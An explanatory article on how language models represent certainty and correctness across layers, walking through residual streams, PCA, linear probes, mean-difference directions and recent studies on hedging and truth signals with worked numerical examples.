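# How certainty and uncertainty are represented across transformer layers

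## What hidden states, principal components and probes measure

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers search these vectors for information that the output leaves out, such as certainty. A model can write "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as fluently as it writes that Canberra is. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) open *The Confidence Manifold* with nearly the same sentence to ask whether the vectors behind a mistake differ from the vectors behind a fact. The answer depends on which kind of certainty is meant and on how the tool used to look for the difference works.

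### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. In LLaMa-7B, one of two models that Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo mapped in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through the model's layers (32 in LLaMa-7B). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, so the vector for "Australia" can include information from "Sydney" and "capital". Each layer also has a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

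A token's hidden state is the vector the model has for that token after a given layer. In most current language models, this vector can include information only from the token itself and the tokens before it. Many studies, including Cho and colleagues', therefore use the hidden state of the last token, which can include information from the whole statement.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

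h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state that enters layer l, and F(h(l)) is the combined output of the layer's attention and MLP. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so every hidden state is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel that each layer reads from and writes to. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096 and starts at (1, 0). If one layer adds (0.5, 2) and the next adds (0.5, −0.5), the hidden state becomes (2, 1.5). The second coordinate keeps 1.5 of the 2 that the first of these layers added, because information in the stream persists until a later layer cancels it.

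Vectors from different layers can be compared because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. The hidden state after layer 20 has the same coordinates as the one after layer 10, so subtracting the earlier vector from the later one gives the sum of what layers 11 through 20 added. If each layer instead replaced the hidden state with a new vector, the seventh number after one layer would have no particular relation to the seventh number after the next.

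Individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which usually span many coordinates.

Layers that share a coordinate system can still arrange their representations differently. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) tracked protein sequences and images through transformers trained on such data. In the first 40 per cent of the protein models' layers, about half of each sequence's nearest neighbours changed from one layer to the next. In the long middle stretch of the larger models, fewer than a tenth changed. Some newer designs also drop the simple update rule. In *Ablate and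 Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model that keeps several parallel streams and mixes them at each layer. They note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

One reason to look at every layer, even though only the last one feeds the output, is that the last layer is often not the most informative. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored every layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains between 2 and 16 per cent.

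### Five things called certainty

Papers on this subject use "certainty" and "confidence" for at least five different things.

| Term | What it belongs to | In the Sydney example |
|---|---|---|
| Worded certainty | The text | "Sydney must be the capital" against "Sydney might be the capital" |
| Output uncertainty | The model's probabilities | 0.70 on Sydney, 0.25 on Canberra, 0.05 on Melbourne |
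| Truth | The world | False: the capital is Canberra |
| Correctness signal | The hidden state | A score computed from the vector, lower for Sydney than for Canberra |
| Verbalised confidence | The model's report on its own answer | "I am 90% sure" |

Any of them can change without the others changing. Replacing "might" with "must" raises worded certainty but doesn't change which city is the capital. Output uncertainty usually means entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which grows as the probabilities spread out. The three probabilities in the table have an entropy of 1.08 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equal probabilities. A model that put 0.98 on Sydney and 0.01 on each of the others would have an entropy of only 0.16 bits, even though its top answer would be wrong.

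Another weakness of single-token entropy, which Cho and colleagues mention, is that it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to phrase them. If a model splits its probability between "Sydney" and "The city of Sydney", token entropy is high even though both answers name the same city. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups.

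Papers use "confidence" to mean different things, which can mislead readers who compare them. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), "internal confidence" means answer probabilities and semantic entropy, both of which describe the output. Cho and colleagues use "confidence" for the correctness signal in the hidden state. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) distinguishes the senses more clearly, listing entropy and probability margins separately from hedging words and stated scores.

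Researchers mostly compare such measures by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a method scores three true statements 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the method's scores gives 0.17, which is as informative as 0.83 once someone notices the reversal. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that rates its true answers 99 and its false ones 98 has an AUROC of 1, however overconfident it is.

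In real models, measures of certainty differ in how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares four signals on the same items: entropy over twenty sampled answers, the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, a classifier on hidden states, and a stated confidence rating from 0 to 100. The first three distinguished failures from successes with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.84, while the stated rating was at chance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for hidden-state classifiers on items where verbalised confidence is close to chance.

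The confidence a model states may track something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that it predicted whether a model would commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence also shifts with the wording of the request, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work showing this.

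Hidden-state measures do not always outperform output-based ones. In *Knowing Without Naming*, both output-based measures beat the hidden-state classifier. Cho and colleagues found that the hidden state did much better than output-based measures on questions built around popular misconceptions, but about as well on ordinary questions. A hidden state can also contain much more information about one kind of certainty than another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that hidden states just before the answer accounted for 39 per cent of the variance in a model's verbalised confidence, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

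### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. The method dates from 1901, and its use on neural networks predates the transformer. In 1991, Elman used it to trace the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

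Four invented hidden states with two coordinates each are enough to show the steps.

| Statement | Hidden state | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia (true) | (9, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia (false) | (9, 1) | (4, −1) |
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | (1, 3) | (−4, 1) |
| Lyon is the capital of France (false) | (1, 1) | (−4, −1) |

Centring comes first: compute the average vector m, here (5, 2), and subtract it from each hidden state. Next comes the covariance matrix,

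C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − m)(hᵢ − m)ᵀ

whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries record how far two coordinates rise and fall together. In the example the variances are 16 and 1, and the other entries are 0. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The stretch factor λ equals the variance of the data along v. Here the leading eigenvector is (1, 0), though (−1, 0) would serve equally well, and it accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94 per cent. The last step is to project: multiply each centred vector by v, coordinate by coordinate, and add up. The four statements land at 4, 4, −4 and −4.

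The first principal component separates the statements by country. The statements about Canberra and Sydney fall at one point and those about Paris and Lyon at another, so the component's AUROC for detecting truth is exactly 0.5 (counting a tie as half). The second component, which explains 6 per cent of the variance, separates true statements from false ones perfectly. Someone who plotted only the first component would conclude that these vectors contain no information about truth.

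If the countries are closer together, with a first coordinate of 5.5 for Australia and 4.5 for France, the variance of that coordinate falls to 0.25. The first principal component then becomes the truth direction, with 80 per cent of the total variance. The gap between true and false has not changed, only the choice of statements, so a first component describes the dataset as much as it describes the model.

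In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated along the top two principal components in two LLaMA-2 models, using datasets constructed to vary little in anything but truth. The scikit-learn tutorial *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression* deliberately constructs a case where the first principal component predicts poorly. About 93 per cent of the variance in its data lies along one of two directions, while the quantity to predict depends on the other. Predicting from the first principal component does slightly worse than always guessing the average (R² of −0.026, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average). Predicting from one component chosen with the help of the labels gives an R² of 0.658.

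A PCA plot of the same model can also change depending on whether extremely long vectors are included and whether the data are centred. A few such vectors can dominate the variance and hide the structure among the rest. Ning and colleagues found them at the first position of a text in both models they studied. They also skipped centring to keep the origin in view. Without centring, the leading direction tends to point towards the average vector, regardless of how the statements differ.

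### Probes and mean differences

A linear probe starts from the labels instead. Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for the inner layers of neural networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The usual version for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression:

p(true | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The researcher supplies hidden states with their labels, and a fitting procedure adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure usually also penalises large weights. For the four statements above, w = (0, 2) and b = −4 would work. Canberra gets σ(2) = 0.88 and Sydney gets σ(−2) = 0.12, while the country coordinate has weight 0 and so doesn't affect the result. The vector w is the probe's direction. If a probe works, the hidden state contains the information in a form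 a linear rule can extract. Testing whether later layers use that information requires intervening on the model.

The mean difference is the average hidden state of one group minus that of the other, here (5, 3) − (5, 1) = (0, 2). It needs no fitting, and projecting a hidden state onto it gives a score. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls it a "mass-mean" probe and treats it as one of several ways to find a truth direction, alongside logistic regression.

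In the toy example the two methods agree. They part when the groups are noisier in one direction than in another, and cosine similarity shows by how much. It is the product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Suppose the means of two groups differ by (3, 1), and the variance within each group is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The mean difference points mostly along the first coordinate, but a well-trained logistic probe gives that coordinate less weight because it is noisier, and settles near the direction (1/3, 1). The two directions are 53 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the spread within each group is Gaussian, the mean difference reaches an AUROC of 0.78 and the probe 0.84. Two papers can therefore correctly report rather different "truth directions" for the same layer of the same model.

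Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even a cosine of 0.2 is far larger than expected by chance, though it would look negligible in two dimensions.

A probe's score on its own training examples is not very informative, because hidden states have so many coordinates. A straight line can separate three points in a plane however they are labeled true or false, unless the points lie on one line. In general, with n coordinates, a linear rule can fit any such labels on up to n + 1 points, barring special alignments. TruthfulQA, the collection of misconception questions that Cho and colleagues used, has 817 questions. One right and one wrong answer to each gives 1,634 hidden states, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of each hidden state in a model like LLaMa-7B, so a probe could fit even randomly assigned labels.

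The remedy is held-out testing, which means fitting the probe on some examples and scoring it on others. Cho and colleagues split the questions into five parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other four. They keep all answers to one question in the same part, since otherwise "Sydney" could appear in the training data and a near copy of it in the test data. Tested this way, their probes reach AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on eleven models. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones.

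Researchers using these tools have proposed four views of how certainty appears across layers. The first is that deep layers reorganise the hidden states, so that certain and uncertain statements are arranged differently there than in earlier layers. The second, simpler view is that the average hidden states of certain and uncertain statements differ, but only in a few dimensions. The third is that a model has several separate uncertainty signals, which a single direction would not distinguish. The fourth is that uncertainty appears more in how a statement's hidden state changes from layer to layer than in its position at any one layer.

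## The view that deep layers reorganise certain and uncertain statements

Researchers often describe a transformer's early layers as processing words and its deeper layers as processing meaning. If so, "might" enters the model as one more word, and only later do the hidden states reflect that a whole claim is in doubt. Certain and uncertain statements could then be arranged differently in the early and deep layers. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) argue for this view in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, using measurements on three small models. They study how certain the wording is in the text a model reads, not how confident the model is in its own output.

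### The sentence pairs

The sentences that Sridhar and colleagues ran through the models are about policy, although their abstract describes the data as clinical statements, such as "is consistent with" versus "may be consistent with". The sentences come from a corpus that Anthropic released in 2024 after measuring how much written arguments change people's minds. It has 56 opinionated claims on 28 topics, with arguments of about 250 words for each claim. One claim is "Social media companies should be required to label AI-generated content." The paper's opening illustration is medical, and shows a model's advice about a heart attack covering more options after a prompt ending in "could" than after one ending in "should".

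To build the pairs, the researchers searched for sentences containing "must" or "should" and replaced the verb with a gap. Each prompt asks the model to fill the gap with either a certain or an uncertain verb, such as "must" or "might", "should" or "could". The researchers then supply the answer, ending one copy of the prompt with "(A" and the other with "(B". Both copies contain both verbs and differ only in that final letter. In the examples they print, A is always the more certain verb.

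This gave 3,114 pairs, or 6,228 prompts. The corpus has only 56 claims, so many pairs must repeat a claim unless some of the sentences come from the arguments.

The choice of verbs matters too, because "must" has two senses. "Alex must be at school" can state a duty (Alex's parents won't let him skip it) or a conclusion (his room is empty, so he is probably at school). Linguists call the duty sense "root" and the other "epistemic", and only the epistemic sense expresses certainty. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) cites counts from mostly written American English in which "must" has the root sense 84 per cent of the time, as it does in "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy". Changing "must" to "might" in that sentence turns a demand into a guess, so it changes more than the degree of certainty.

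Language models can represent the two senses differently. Başar and colleagues classified each "must" by comparing its vector with the average vector for each sense. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest of their seven models, this method was correct 93 per cent of the time when a preceding sentence made the sense clear. On isolated sentences, it correctly classified 98 per cent of the duties but only 19 per cent of the conclusions, because the vectors for "must" were usually closer to the duty average. The researchers summed the last four layers' vectors, so their results can't show at what depth the two senses separate.

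### Growing distances

For every prompt, Sridhar and colleagues recorded the final token's hidden state at each layer. Their measure, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is the average distance between the two hidden states in a pair:

MSU(l) = (1/N) Σ |hᵢ(l, certain) − hᵢ(l, uncertain)|

Here N is the number of pairs, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. If the two hidden states in a pair differ by (3, 4), the distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5. If a second pair differs by (−3, −4), its distance is also 5. The MSU of the two pairs is then 5, but the mean difference between the certain and uncertain groups is zero because the two shifts cancel. MSU ignores the direction of each shift, so it can be much larger than the length of the mean difference, though never smaller.

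In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MSU rises twelvefold, from 2.67 at the first layer (layer 0) to 31.96 at the last (layer 15). Sridhar and colleagues report a steady rise with depth in the two Qwen models as well.

| Model | Layers | MSU averaged over layers | Change in the PCA plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 24 | 11.52 | Clusters change places at layers 17 and 23 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 24 | 16.97 | Clusters change places at layers 13 to 15 |
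| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 9.36 | Components change orientation in the last layer |

In the Llama model, most of the increase comes late. The distance averages 9.36 across the sixteen layers, but it is 31.96 at the last layer and averages about 7.9 across the other fifteen, a quarter of the final value. Because layers add to the residual stream, the distance between two prompts can grow only if a layer adds something different to each. The last layers of this model evidently do this far more than the early ones.

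The MSU curves of the two Qwen models have nearly the same shape. Sridhar and colleagues take this as a hint that sensitivity to uncertainty expressed in words may arise in late layers in all models that generate text one token at a time.

### Clusters that change places

For the other half of the evidence, Sridhar and colleagues ran a separate PCA on each layer's hidden states and plotted the prompts on the first two principal components. In all three models, the certain and uncertain prompts formed separate clusters.

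In some deeper layers of the Qwen models, the clusters swap positions. In Qwen2.5, for example, the uncertain cluster lies on one side of the certain cluster at layer 10 and on the other side at layer 17. Sridhar and colleagues call this a "geometric inversion". For Llama, they describe plots that are fairly stable through the early and middle layers, but the orientation of the components changes in the final layer.

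They infer from the clusters that the models encode uncertainty linearly, since a straight line can divide the two groups on the plot. This inference assumes that the line separates certainty from uncertainty rather than the letter A from the letter B.

They take the inversion as evidence of reorganisation, reasoning that if the same two groups change places, the deep layers must represent the distinction in a new way. They suggest that the model moves from representing words and syntax to representing uncertainty in a form suited to the task. This inference assumes that positions on different layers' plots are comparable, even though PCA is fitted separately at each layer and the direction of each axis is arbitrary. It also assumes that a change in how the vectors are arranged is a change in what they represent.

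Sridhar and colleagues interpret the rise in MSU as growing sensitivity. Since it is largest in the last layers, they conclude that the models treat uncertainty expressed in words as a high-level feature of meaning. This interpretation assumes that a distance of 30 in a late layer represents a bigger effect than a distance of 3 in an early one, regardless of the typical vector length in each layer.

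The case is appealing because two different calculations point to similar depths. The clusters in Qwen1.5 first change places at layer 13, and MSU rises sharply at layers 13 to 23, according to the paper's appendix. The first result concerns how the prompts are arranged and the second how far apart they are, so the depths could have differed.

The paper is tentative in places (the inversion is "potentially signaling" a transition) and lists the small range of models as a limitation. None of its experiments changes a hidden state to see whether the output changes. The first author's research proposal, Srivarshinee S (2026), *Controllable Epistemic Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, outlines plans for such experiments, including steering and activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. The proposal also includes plans for medical and legal test sets.

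### Earlier and more gradual emergence

Other studies of modality and hedging mostly find the relevant distinctions well before the last layers. They define certainty differently, so none directly repeats the experiment with *must* and *might*.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how plausible an event is, using sentences that contain no hedging at all. They sorted events into four categories:

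- probable, such as chilling a drink with ice
- improbable, such as chilling it with snow
- impossible, such as chilling it with fire
- inconceivable, such as chilling it with yesterday

For each pair of categories, they computed the mean difference between the representations of matched sentences at the final full stop, which they call a modal difference vector. They tested each vector by projecting two new sentences onto it and checking whether the right one scored higher.

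Vectors separated inconceivable events from the rest in the earliest layers. Probable and impossible events became separable next, then probable and improbable ones, and finally improbable and impossible ones. The same order appeared during training and as models grew larger. This supports gradual emergence, with coarse distinctions first and fine ones later. It is also stronger evidence than a growing distance, because accuracy here depends only on which of two sentences scores higher. Multiplying all of a layer's hidden states by ten would multiply its MSU by ten but leave this accuracy unchanged.

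Lepori and colleagues limited their layer analysis to models with at least 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) because the vectors worked less well in smaller ones. All three models in *Mapping Clinical Doubt* are below that size. But judging whether an event is plausible may well take more knowledge of the world than telling "must" from "might", so the threshold may not apply to the second task.

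Steering experiments gave preliminary but encouraging results. Adding the vectors to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B made the models' continuations stranger in the expected order. The unaltered Gemma model completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" and "ruler". Adding the vector for impossible events gave "telescope" and "microscope".

Hedging in a model's own answers is closer to certainty expressed in words. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". They then compared the questions that drew the most and the least hedged answers, using the answering model's hidden states at the last token of each question, before it had written any answer.

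In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters in PCA plots from the middle layers onwards. Ji and colleagues also computed a direction, the mean difference between the groups, for each of three sets of questions. These directions had high cosine similarity in the middle and later layers. This compares datasets at the same layer, so it doesn't show whether the direction changes from one layer to the next. Adding the direction to the hidden states made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged.

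These results are consistent with a signal that appears around the middle of the network and remains available. They isolate wording less tightly than matched pairs would, because hedged and firm answers come from different questions, and those that draw hedged answers may be harder or more obscure. Hedging also does not closely follow output uncertainty. In Llama-3.1-8B, its correlation with semantic entropy was 0.59 on one set of questions and 0.05 on another.

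The sharpest contrast with the late rise in MSU comes from a version of the same Llama model. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts, some of them from the same Anthropic corpus. They then measured the correlation between the hidden states of assertive and unassertive texts at each layer. The correlation was lowest at layers 5 and 6 of 16, where MSU is still low.

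Correlation ignores vector length, which could explain part of the disagreement. The extra training and the use of whole texts instead of a single answer letter could also contribute. The peak at layers 5 and 6 also depends on a small group of assertive texts. Tsujimura and Tagade chose the dividing line that best separated the hidden states, which left 25 texts on the assertive side and 620 on the other.

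Older work on BERT, a model that reads a sentence in both directions, found no layer that stood out. Wagner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Probing BERT's ability to encode sentence modality and modal verb sense*, trained linear probes at each of its 12 layers to identify the sense of verbs such as "could", "must" and "may". When one probe covered all the verbs, no layer captured the senses well. The duty sense was the only one where the probes fairly consistently beat the baseline of guessing each verb's most common sense.

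Training a separate probe for each verb worked much better. On the larger of two datasets, accuracy ranged from 84 per cent for "could" to 98 per cent for "may". Wagner and Zarrieß conclude that BERT represents the senses of each verb separately, with no general "epistemic" sense that the verbs share.

If newer models do the same, the step from "must" to "might" and the step from "should" to "could" may lie along different directions. MSU would not detect this because it averages the distances for both kinds of pair and ignores direction. Comparing the mean differences for the two pairs of verbs would show whether their directions differ.

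## The view that the signal is a shift between two averages in a few dimensions

Unlike MSU, the mean difference keeps the direction of a change. If the hidden states of two groups of statements differ mainly by one common shift, their averages contain most of what a probe could learn. This view grew out of work on truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark argued for using the mean difference rather than logistic regression to find the direction along which a model represents truth.

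As the earlier example showed, a logistic probe tilts away from noisy coordinates: with a mean difference of (3, 1) and variances of 9 and 1, it settles near (1/3, 1). The tilt helps it classify, but its direction is no longer the one along which the average true and false statements differ. A correction connects the two directions:

Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. In the example, the correction divides 3 by 9 and 1 by 1, which gives (1/3, 1). The corrected version is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier from 1936.

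In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes based on the difference between the two averages worked on new kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression did. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" sentences classified Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy. These probes were not simply detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial facts, so they could not separate what is true from what people commonly believe.

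### Eleven models and partial least squares

TruthfulQA helps distinguish truth from popularity because the popular answer to its questions is often false. Cho and colleagues used it on 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model every question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, which kept the topic constant, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. At the best layer, linear probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs from 0.80 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B.

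The labels mark only whether an answer is correct, although the paper calls the signal "confidence". A firmly worded mistake and a hedged one both count as wrong. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. These results therefore describe a correctness signal, and they apply to words like "must" and "might" only by analogy.

Cho and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS), a method similar to PCA that also uses the labels, to count the dimensions of this signal. The first PLS component is the direction whose scores have the highest covariance with the label, coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. PLS then removes what that component accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder.

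With two groups, the first PLS direction is the mean difference. The covariance between coordinate j and the label y is

cov(hⱼ, y) = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ⱼ − μ⁻ⱼ)

where p is the share of right answers. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every coordinate, so the covariances point exactly along μ⁺ − μ⁻. The paper's appendices contain a check on this. After rescaling each coordinate to equal spread, the mean difference and a single PLS component have the same AUROC to three decimals in all nine models that appear in both comparisons.

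With more components, a probe can use a direction other than the mean difference. In the (3, 1) example, adding the second component raises the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84.

| Model | Depth of best layer | Probe on all coordinates | 1 PLS component | Best number of components | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 (3) | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 (3) | 0.68 |
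| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 (3) | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 (4) | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 61% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 (8) | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.86 (3) | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 (5) | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-7B | 75% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 (5) | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 (5) | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 (2) | 0.89 |
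| Qwen2.5-14B | 69% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 (2) | 0.94 |

Every model's performance peaks between 2 and 8 components and then declines as more are added, by 14 points in GPT-2 and by about one point in Qwen2.5-14B. Cho and colleagues take the decline as evidence that the signal occupies few dimensions. They reason that extra components should do no harm if correctness were spread over many directions.

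The number of labelled answers also affects where the peak falls. Each added component gives the probe another way to fit chance patterns in the training data, and the researchers had only 817 questions. With many more questions, the later components would presumably lower the score less. In a second sweep on Qwen2-7B, the TruthfulQA peak was at 12 components instead of 5, although the score at 8 was almost the same. On three other sets of questions, the peak was at 2, 3 and 5.

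A linear probe that combines five components adds them into one score, which corresponds to a single direction in the original hidden state. The sweep's result of "2 to 8 dimensions" is therefore the size of the space to search for that direction, not the number of separate correctness signals in the model. Cho and colleagues say they don't know what the individual components represent.

In nine of the eleven models, the probe on all coordinates scores higher than the best point of the sweep, by up to 7 points in Gemma-2-2B. In another comparison in the same paper, a rule based on eight components matches or beats a full linear probe. Scores for the same model evidently vary by several points between set-ups, so a one- or two-point difference between neighbouring component counts means little.

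### The two-centroid rule

Inside the PLS space, Cho and colleagues replaced the trained probe with something simpler. They averaged the right answers to get one centroid, μ_c, and the wrong answers to get another, μ_i. A new hidden state x then gets a score according to which centroid is nearer:

conf(x) = exp(−|x − μ_c|) / (exp(−|x − μ_c|) + exp(−|x − μ_i|))

Suppose the right answers have their centroid, or average, at (3, 0) and the wrong ones at (0, 4). A new answer at (0, 0) is 3 away from the first centroid and 4 from the second. Its score is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0183) = 0.73, so the rule classifies it as correct. An answer at (0, 2) is 3.6 from the first centroid and 2 from the second, and scores 0.17. Points equally far from both centroids score 0.5 and form a straight boundary halfway between them.

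The 0.73 is not a 73 per cent chance of being right. Multiplying every coordinate by ten would raise it to 0.99995 but leave the order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

The rule did as well as more elaborate ones. The researchers compared it with four classifiers that can exploit structure a pair of averages misses:

- Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of the data in each direction into account.
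- The nearest-neighbour method looks for local clusters.
- A kernel support vector machine can draw a curved boundary.
- The nearest-convex-hull method measures the distance to the outer edge of each group.

None of the four beat the centroid rule in any of nine models. On Qwen2-7B the centroid rule reached 0.891 and the others between 0.849 and 0.887. (The paper says that all the methods fall within 0.02 of the linear probe, but the convex-hull method trails by two to five points.)

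The simplest explanation for these results is that right and wrong answers form two clouds of similar shape with different centres. If the clouds differed in shape, or if each consisted of several clusters, at least one of these methods should have benefited. In two further tests on Qwen2-7B, giving each group two centroids lowered the AUROC by 2.4 points, and giving each three lowered it by 1.3. Letting each group have its own covariance raised the AUROC by about 1 point over logistic regression, which is small compared with the variation between test folds.

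This conclusion holds for the space PLS produces, which is where the researchers tested it. PLS keeps directions linearly related to the label, so it can discard curved structure before any classifier is applied. The simple rule has a practical advantage because averages take little data to estimate. With 400 labelled answers from Qwen2-7B, it scored 0.907, against 0.894 for logistic regression.

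### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

On TruthfulQA, measures based on the output do badly. In four models that Cho and colleagues compared, token entropy was at chance, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60, and the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. Another output measure, P(True), which is the probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct, scored 0.44 to 0.64. TruthfulQA's questions target false beliefs that a model may have picked up from its training text, so the model can be most certain where it is wrong.

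On ordinary questions the gap closes. The next table compares P(True) with the centroid rule on Qwen2-7B.

| Questions | P(True) | Centroid rule |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (claims to check) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

For science questions, asking the model is nearly as good as examining its hidden states. The advantage of the hidden state therefore rests on one dataset, so it matters what the probe detects there. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, so length does not explain the result. Cho and colleagues also put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of the answers, and probes trained on the original answers still scored 0.93 on new questions. But the wording of the answers themselves did not change, so if popular myths tend to sound alike, a probe that had only learned how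 myths sound could still pass this test.

### From one dataset to another

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA does poorly on other datasets. Averaged over SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, its AUROC ran from 0.39 in Mistral-7B to 0.66 in Qwen2-7B. On HaluEval, a set of correct and invented answers, it fell to between 0.18 and 0.47, so in most models it ranked invented answers above correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.98 or more in nearly every model, so the signal was still present.

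Training on several datasets at once and testing on a held-out one reversed most of the drop in the larger models. Mistral-7B rose from 0.39 to 0.81 and Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.91, while the three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models are the smallest and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be the reason.

The HaluEval result looks odd at first. Cho and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only 0.08 in size between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions. Directions at nearly a right angle ought to give a score near chance, not far below it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied a version of cosine similarity that could resolve this. It weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

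cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are at a right angle, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the data have variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the numerator is −9 + 1 = −8 and the denominator is 10. The weighted cosine is therefore −0.8, and the two directions rank the data in nearly opposite orders. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

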